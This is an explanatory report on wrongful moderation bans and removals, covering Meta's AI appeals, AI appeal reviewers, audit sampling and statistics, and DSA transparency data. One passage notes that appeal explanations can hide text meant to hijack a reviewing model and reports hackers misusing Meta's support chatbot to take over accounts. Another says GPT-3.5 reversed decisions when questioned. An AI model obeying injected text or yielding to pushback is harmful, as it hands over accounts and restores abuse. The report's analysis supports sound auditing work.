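### Meta's account bans

Someone who is mistakenly banned loses much more than a single post. In March 2026, Camille Hanson learned that Meta had flagged the Facebook and Instagram accounts of her English-teaching business, which had nearly a million followers, over alleged fraud and deception. *Meta's AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts* (Constantin, 2026) reports that she appealed, and that a week later Meta rejected the appeal and told her she couldn't request another review.

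Meta also banned Athenia Rodney, who runs the group JuneteenthNY, over alleged child exploitation material. Hackers had taken over her accounts. She sent identity documents, complained to a US regulator and messaged Meta employees, but nothing worked until *The New York Times* intervened.

More than 60,000 people have signed a petition asking Meta to explain its bans and let a person review appeals. The petition shows widespread anger but not how many bans were wrong. According to Constantin, Meta said in March that AI would judge more accounts and handle more appeals. Meta could do this and still keep its promise to involve people in appeals over disabled accounts, if AI handles most appeals and people handle a few.

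Meta's spokesman said the company's older tools had banned all five accounts the *Times* raised. If so, those bans aren't evidence against the new language models, but they are still evidence that the appeal process is failing.

The Oversight Board criticized that process on June 4, in its first review of a permanent ban, citing serious concerns about due process. *Account Ban For Targeting Public Figures* (2026) upheld the ban. The account, which had more than 70,000 followers, had twice posted a journalist's face with a bullseye over it. The Board had received more than 750 public comments, largely from people who didn't understand their own bans or thought the reasons were wrong. Many said that they couldn't appeal or that no human seemed to have looked at their appeal, and some said that Meta had rejected it within moments.

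The Board wrote that appeals aren't effective if they put a decision through "the same automated process, expecting different results with the same inputs". It wants users to be able to give written reasons, perhaps with tags such as "it's satire", and to still have access to Meta's reasons after losing their account. It also wants human reviewers to have priority over automation in borderline cases.

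The Board found that some of Meta's published rules contradict each other. A 30-day restriction on creating content can follow five strikes according to one page and ten according to another. A user restricted after six strikes would have trouble arguing that Meta had misapplied the rule.

The comments came from people with a reason to complain, and the Board calls the accounts of instant rejections anecdotal. It didn't measure how many appeals Meta decides wrongly. The case was a pilot, so the Board offered principles for the whole industry instead of formal recommendations to Meta, and users still can't appeal their own account bans to the Board.

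The journalist also had trouble getting a fair review and, like Rodney, depended on help that most users don't have. Meta acted on the bullseye posts only after she complained to employees she knew.

### Who should decide an appeal?

The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a US digital rights group, published eight recommendations in July 2026. It wants human moderators to decide appeals promptly and users to be able to add context. It says companies should use automation to help human moderators rather than replace them, and should disclose when and how they use it. It also wants companies to audit their systems for bias, hold outside vendors to the same standards, and regularly assess and publish the effects of their moderation on human rights. The last two recommendations are that lawmakers shouldn't require automated moderation or dictate design choices to favor particular speech.

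Even large platforms may be able to meet the demand for human decisions. The 165 million appeals in the EU average about 226,000 a day. At two minutes each, they would take around 940 eight-hour shifts a day across all the platforms. Careful review of a dialect or a suspended account would take longer, and platforms would need staff for every language. This would be expensive, but these companies are used to employing moderators in much larger numbers.

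People can't always review an appealed post within minutes, but a model can. There seem to be no published tests of how many wrongful removals an AI appeal reviewer reverses, so the case for using one depends mostly on how much its mistakes overlap with those of the model that removed the post.

Suppose a model wrongly removes 1,000 posts and every author appeals to a second model. The first model removed 400 of the posts because it misread a dialect, and the second usually misreads that dialect too. The first model removed the other 600 because of errors that the second mostly doesn't make.

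| Cause of the wrongful removal | Posts | Restored by the second model | Reversal rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misread dialect | 400 | 40 | 10% |
| Quirks of the first model | 600 | 540 | 90% |
| Total | 1,000 | 580 | 58% |

The overall rate is 58%, but dialect speakers get back only one post in ten. They would do badly even if they appealed as often as everyone else.

An appeal to the same model with the same prompt and text will restore very little speech, except where the model's answers vary at random. More reasoning time may not help either, since it didn't reduce GPT-5.2's wrong flags. A model from another vendor is a better choice, because vendors' models often disagree.

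New information should also help. The reviewer could see the thread, the author's explanation, or past cases where the community's moderators allowed the word. But people can lie in an explanation or include text meant to hijack the model. Constantin reports that in May 2026 hackers used Meta's AI customer-service chatbot to attack 34,000 Instagram accounts. A model that can restore a comment needs fewer safeguards than one that can hand over an account.

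A high reversal rate alone doesn't show that the second model judges well. A model that granted every appeal would restore all 1,000 harmless posts, along with every threat whose author appealed. Some models also change their decisions when questioned, as GPT-3.5 did in *LLM-Mod*. A fair test would therefore include appeals from people who did break a rule.

Platforms could sensibly let the second model restore posts but not reject appeals. In the example, 580 authors would get their posts back within minutes. People would decide the other 420 appeals, plus those over real violations that the model declined to restore. However, some abuse would return without anyone checking it. In the EU, a strict reading of Article 20 would also require a person to take part in the automatic restorations.

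Of the 420 harmless posts left for human reviewers, 360 would be in the misread dialect. The reviewers should include speakers of that dialect, who ideally wouldn't see the models' verdicts before deciding. If they kept restoring the same kind of sentence, the platform would have good evidence of an error that both models share. It would still need to check removals at random to find the same error in posts by people who never appeal.

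## How can an audit detect over-enforcement?

Auditors can find wrongful removals by checking only removed posts, but to estimate what share of legitimate posts a model removes, they also need a random sample of the posts that stayed up.

In this invented example, the cycling community's model reviews 100,000 posts in a year and removes 2,000. Auditors randomly select 400 of the removed posts and 400 of those left up, then decide which ones broke a rule.

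| | Posts | Sampled | Weight | Harmless posts in sample | Estimated harmless posts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Removed | 2,000 | 400 | 5 | 160 | 800 |
| Left up | 98,000 | 400 | 245 | 392 | 96,040 |

The first row alone gives the precision: 240 of the 400 sampled removals broke a rule, or 60%. Calculating the false positive rate requires both rows and the weights. A weight is the number of posts in a group divided by the number sampled from it, so each sampled removal stands for 5 posts and each sampled post left up stands for 245. The false positive rate is 800 / (800 + 96,040), or about 0.8%. Without the weights it would appear to be 160/552, or 29%, because removals made up half the sample but only a small share of all posts.

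The second sample changes little for the community as a whole, since nearly everything left up is harmless, but it matters much more for comparing groups. If 40 of the 160 wrongly removed posts are in African American English, the model wrongly removed about 200 such posts in the year. To interpret that number, the auditors need to know how much of the dialect the community contains. If 20 of the 392 harmless posts left up are also in African American English, they represent about 4,900 posts. The false positive rate is then 200/5,100, or 3.9%, for the dialect and about 0.65% for everyone else.

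An audit that measures only overall accuracy can miss over-enforcement. Wei, Zufall and Jia (2023), in *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act*, ran a simple keyword filter on 1.7 million comments from news sites, 5.9% of them toxic. More than 40% of the comments it removed weren't toxic, and it missed two-thirds of the toxic ones. Its accuracy was still nearly 95%, but a filter that removed nothing would have scored 94%.

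### An audit that a community could run

The community should first define the audit's scope. In the theoretical paper *Accounting for Trust and Safety* (2026), Meta employees Agarwal, Sohi and Cornelison recommend restricting each check to one policy area, language, model version and time period. An audit that spans a model update averages the results of two different systems.

The community should also decide in advance which groups it will compare, because more comparisons make a false alarm more likely. Agarwal and colleagues calculate that if 20 independent tests each have a 2.5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one is 39.7%.

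Next, the auditors draw both samples, shuffle them together and hide the model's verdicts, because judges who know that a post was removed may look for a reason to justify the removal. The judges should see each post's thread and the rules in force when it appeared.

At least three members should judge each post separately, since even experienced moderators often disagree. In the slur audit by Chance and Chang, at least five people from the community concerned judged each post, and the researchers kept the share of votes as well as the majority's answer. A community could do the same and publish two error rates, one for removals that most judges thought wrong and one for removals that all judges thought wrong.

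After the verdicts are in, other members label each post's dialect, topic and viewpoint, and the auditors calculate a weighted false positive rate for each group. They should publish a range with every rate. In the example, the figure of 4,900 posts in African American English is based on only 20 sampled posts. The uncertainty in that figure alone means that the dialect's false positive rate could be anywhere from about 2.6% to 5.9%. The auditors should also note how many authors the wrongful removals affected, because ten removals from one person are weaker evidence about a dialect than one from each of ten people.

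The judges make mistakes too. Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, describe a standard correction that Pinterest can apply when language models do the judging. If judges recognize a share *r* of real violations and mistake a share *f* of harmless posts for violations, and they label a share *m* of all posts as violations, the true share is

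*v* = (*m* − *f*) / (*r* − *f*).

A community can estimate *r* and *f* by testing its judges on posts it has already labeled carefully. It needs to do this separately for each dialect. If the judges misread 30% of harmless posts in African American English as violations, and they found 40 wrongful removals of such posts, the actual number is about 57, so the audit would understate over-enforcement for the group it was meant to protect.

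Pinterest's system can't replace such an audit. It has run daily for over a year and estimates the share of views that went to rule-breaking content, so it doesn't count harmless posts that nobody saw because the platform had removed them.

### How many posts are enough?

To compare two groups, auditors need enough rule-abiding posts from each. For an 80% chance of detecting a difference between false positive rates *p*₁ and *p*₂ at the 5% significance level, the number per group is roughly

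*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)².

An audit needs about 745 posts per group to distinguish a wrongful-flag rate of 3% from one of 6%, with about 22 wrongful flags expected in one group and 45 in the other. The required sample falls to about 196 posts per group for rates of 10% and 20%, and rises to about 2,300 for rates of 1% and 2%. With 100 posts per group, an audit would detect the difference between 3% and 6% only about one time in six, so a small audit that finds no gap is weak evidence that none exists.

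If 5% of a community's posts are in African American English, the auditors would have to read about 15,000 random posts to find 745 of them. Stratified sampling avoids most of this. A classifier roughly estimates each post's dialect, and the auditors sample more heavily from the likely posts, then weight the results to correct for the uneven sampling. Wei and colleagues used the same technique to search for missed violations, and their best version saved up to half of the labelling. They point out that a poor classifier makes the audit less efficient but doesn't bias it, because people assign the final labels. Every post must still have some chance of selection, including those classified as standard English.

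With three judges per post and 30 seconds per judgment, judging 1,490 posts would take about 37 hours. A large subreddit could split that work among 20 volunteers. A small forum may not get 745 posts in the dialect in a year, so it would do better to test the model with texts written for the purpose.

### Pairs, test sets and silent trials

In a paired test, auditors give the model two versions of a post that differ in one respect. One might be in African American English and the other in standard English, or one might mention a lesbian and the other a straight woman. A pair that differs in opinion could be "Helmet laws save lives, and opponents ignore the evidence" and "Helmet laws cost lives, and supporters ignore the evidence."

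When an audit compares dialect and standard versions of the same text, only the pairs that get different verdicts help show whether dialect matters. If the model flags just the dialect version of 30 pairs and just the standard version of 10, dialect probably matters, because chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven only about 0.2% of the time. Paired tests give the most direct evidence that a feature changes the model's decision, but they don't show how often real members lose posts, since that depends on what they write. Speakers of the dialect should write or check the texts, because software can produce sentences that nobody would say.

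Functional tests check for specific kinds of mistakes. HateCheck, a 2021 test set, groups short texts by the feature they test, such as a reclaimed slur, a neutral mention of an identity or a post that quotes hate speech to condemn it. It contains 3,728 human-checked cases, according to *Same Sentence, Different Construct* (2026), which used it to audit four current models.

*A Modular Taxonomy for Hate Speech Definitions* (2025) shows that an audit can identify which kinds of legitimate speech a model misjudges. Llama 3, a 2024 model from Meta, misjudged 94% of texts that quoted hate to condemn it and 71% of those with reclaimed slurs, but only 8% of neutral mentions of an identity. It seldom missed hate, so a higher threshold for flagging text might have reduced these errors. An older model from Mistral misjudged 77% of the condemning quotations but also missed 42% of implied insults, so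 changing its threshold would have reduced one kind of error and increased the other.

A failed functional test proves that a model has a weakness. A pass is weaker evidence, because HateCheck has been public for years and a model may have seen its sentences in training. Some tests also contain very few examples. In one set of results, *SEAHateCheck* (2026), which extends the method to Southeast Asian languages, reports model accuracy on slurs ranging from 0% to 100%. Every score was close to a multiple of one-eighth, which suggests that there were only eight such sentences.

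HateCheck also covers only hate speech. A community could write its own private test set, with 20 variations each on the chain joke, the "dyke ride" invitation and the polite argument against helmets.

In a silent trial, the model judges every real post that members submit but takes no action, and the human moderators work as usual without seeing its verdicts. Wikimedia planned a similar option for Automoderator, a tool that undoes bad edits on Wikipedia. A planning ticket lists "Log-only or Reverting" among the settings that each community would control.

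Suppose moderators removed 200 of a month's 10,000 posts, and the model would have removed 300, including 140 of the same ones. They disagreed about 220 posts. Members should judge all 220 without knowing whether the model or the moderators selected each one for removal. They should also judge a sample of the 140 posts that both selected and a sample of the 9,640 that neither did, because the model and the moderators could make the same mistake.

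Hospitals have more experience with silent trials. *Generating Real‐World Evidence From AI Deployed in Health Systems* explains that silent use can show how accurate a model is locally, how well it works for different groups and how many alerts it will produce. Finding out whether it improves outcomes requires a comparison, ideally randomized, with people whose care the model influences. Likewise, a silent trial of a moderation model can measure how many harmless posts it would remove, but not whether members would then stop posting or moderators would start deferring to it. *Clinical AI Beyond Development* reports that even medicine has no formal guidance on how to run silent trials.

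### Who should judge?

The choice of judges can change an audit's result. Chen and Lee (2026), in *Whose Judgments Count?*, analyzed how 16,221 people in the US rated 102,463 comments from Twitter, Reddit and 4chan. For the same comments, women had an estimated 33% chance of wanting a comment removed, compared with 30% for men. The estimate was 39% for Asian respondents, the highest of any racial group, and 35% for Black respondents.

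The researchers then simulated teams of 20 moderators. For each comment, a team member chosen at random from those who had rated it decided whether to remove it. The researchers ran 2,000 simulations for each mix of moderators and calculated how much the removals reduced the toxicity that each group perceived.

Moderation generally protected a group better when more of the moderators belonged to it. It reduced the toxicity that women perceived by 22.5% when 10% of the moderators were men, but by only 12% when 90% were men. When teams matched the US population, Black people still got the least protection of any racial group, and lesbian, gay and bisexual people got less than others. That second gap closed only when lesbian, gay and bisexual people made up about 40% of the moderators.

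Even when a majority vote of five moderators decided each comment, Black users remained less protected than white users until about 60% of the moderators were Black. This is partly because a group that makes up 12% of moderators will have a majority on only about 1.4% of randomly chosen panels of five.

Chen and Lee's study measures "protection", meaning the removal of comments that a group finds toxic, whether or not they broke a rule. It doesn't measure over-enforcement or examine whose harmless posts were removed. The raters were paid online workers applying their own standards, the comments were unusually contentious, and the majority votes relied partly on a model's estimates of how people would have voted. Still, the results show that a demographically representative panel can neglect a minority's judgment.

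The judges in an audit of wrongful removals should know what each post means and what the community allows. Few people may know both, so dialect speakers could first explain any post in their dialect, and experienced community members could then apply the rule. If the two groups still disagree about whether a post was harmless, the audit should report a separate error rate based on each group's judgments instead of letting the larger group outvote the smaller. Chen and Lee favor a related approach called jury learning, in which developers choose whose judgments a classifier will imitate, and in what proportions.

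A community can find dialect speakers without building profiles of its members. It could post an open invitation, ask volunteers which dialects they speak, and test them on a few sentences such as "I been told you that chain was done." It needn't link their answers to their accounts, and speakers from outside the community could help if too few members volunteer.

The auditors also need to label the posts, but the labels can describe the text instead of its author. Software can suggest which posts to sample, people can confirm the dialect, and the auditors can delete the labels after publishing the totals. This measures how the model treats African American English, but not how it treats Black people in general, since many write in standard English. The audit is therefore incomplete, but a permanent list of members by race or sexuality would be more dangerous.

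### Testing again when the model changes

An audit can go out of date even if the community changes nothing, because a chatbot's refusals can change without notice. Dai and colleagues detected such changes with AI Watchman, a system that repeats the same tests on OpenAI's and DeepSeek's models every week or two. They used the same version of each Wikipedia passage every time, so later edits to the article couldn't explain a change in the results.

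GPT-4.1's refusal rate for passages on Israel's global image rose from 20% to 60% in only two weeks. GPT-5's new refusals about abortion came from only two pages.

To check for random variation, the researchers ran some passages through GPT-4.1 another 100 times. It refused "History of abortion" every time and never refused "Skilled worker", an unrelated control. It refused "Anti-abortion movements" 75 times, although it had not refused that passage before. A single run could easily have been misleading, so an auditor should repeat each test and include controls.

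The refusals weren't decisions about community posts, and about 70% of GPT-4.1's refusals cited the length of the text, which has little to do with moderation. OpenAI's moderation endpoint is more relevant because a platform might use it to screen posts. Its results stayed constant between announced updates, but it flagged some harmless text, including an account of the car accident that killed Joe Biden's first wife and daughter.

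A community could apply the same method to its own moderator by running a fixed set of harmless posts through it every week, several times each, with the real prompt and threshold. Outsiders usually can't do this because they don't know the prompt or the threshold. The community should also record every change to the prompt, since Palla and colleagues warn that untracked changes make policy-as-prompt systems harder to audit.

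### What the Digital Services Act makes public

Since July 2025, platforms have had to use standard templates for the accuracy indicators that the Digital Services Act requires. The templates ask for accuracy, precision and recall, which is the share of violations that a system catches. Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci (2026), in *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms*, collected the first results, for the second half of 2025. These are four of the eight platforms' figures about themselves:

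| Platform | Accuracy | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 100% | 96% | 52% |
| Pinterest | 92% | 96% | 93% |
| Snapchat | 84% | 94% | 95% |
| YouTube (user content) | 98.9% | 86.4% | 0.15% |

The templates don't ask for a false positive rate. It can sometimes be calculated from accuracy, precision and recall, but only if all three describe the same posts. Snapchat's figures can't. Given 100 violations, a system with Snapchat's precision and recall would catch 95, miss 5 and wrongly remove about 6 harmless posts. That is 11 mistakes in at least 106 posts, so its accuracy would be at least 89%, but Snapchat reports 84%. Pinterest's figures are consistent with each other, but they imply that about three-quarters of the posts tested broke a rule and that the system flagged about 11% of the harmless ones, so the test set can't resemble ordinary posts on Pinterest.

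A moderation system with high precision can still make many mistakes. Facebook reported taking about 172 million actions on its own initiative under its terms in those six months. If 100 million of them were automatic removals with a precision of 96%, 4 million of those removals would have been wrong.

Very large platforms must break the indicators down by official EU language, but only Facebook and Instagram covered all 24. Even complete figures would group African American English, second-language English and standard English together.

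Agarwal and colleagues point out that the Act doesn't define accuracy. A platform could define it as the share of decisions that it didn't reverse on appeal, and then improve the figure by granting fewer appeals. They propose using reversals as a minimum count of mistakes instead. If a platform promises that at most 3% of removals will be wrong, then removes a million posts and reverses 47,000 of those removals, it has broken its promise unless more than 36% of the reversals were themselves mistakes. This works even if most people never appeal. But the Act doesn't require platforms to set such a target, and Agarwal and colleagues warn that the method can't detect discrimination.

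The Act's public database records individual moderation decisions, but it doesn't include the posts. The eight platforms submitted 630 million records in those six months. Researchers can count the stated reasons and see whether a platform says it used automation, but they can't check whether a removed post broke a rule. They also can't calculate a false positive rate from the database, because it leaves out posts that stayed up.

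The records are also unreliable. YouTube reported about 30 million actions taken on its own initiative under its terms for user content, but the database contained only about 170,000. Facebook and Instagram reported extensive automated moderation but marked no records as fully automated. An earlier study, *Automated Transparency* (2024), found that the database's structure left platforms a lot of discretion over what to disclose.

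Very large platforms must pay for an independent audit every year to assess whether they meet their legal duties. A platform could have a compliant complaints system and still remove far more harmless posts in one dialect than in another. An auditor would find this disparity only by sampling posts and judging whether they were harmless.

Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act offers outsiders the best chance of detecting over-enforcement, because it lets approved researchers request internal data from very large platforms to study risks to society. Trujillo and colleagues cite work from 2024 that found substantial barriers to using it. Researchers studying wrongful removal would have to request the text of removed posts, the threads around them and a random sample of posts left up. They would have to do this before the platform permanently deleted the removed posts.
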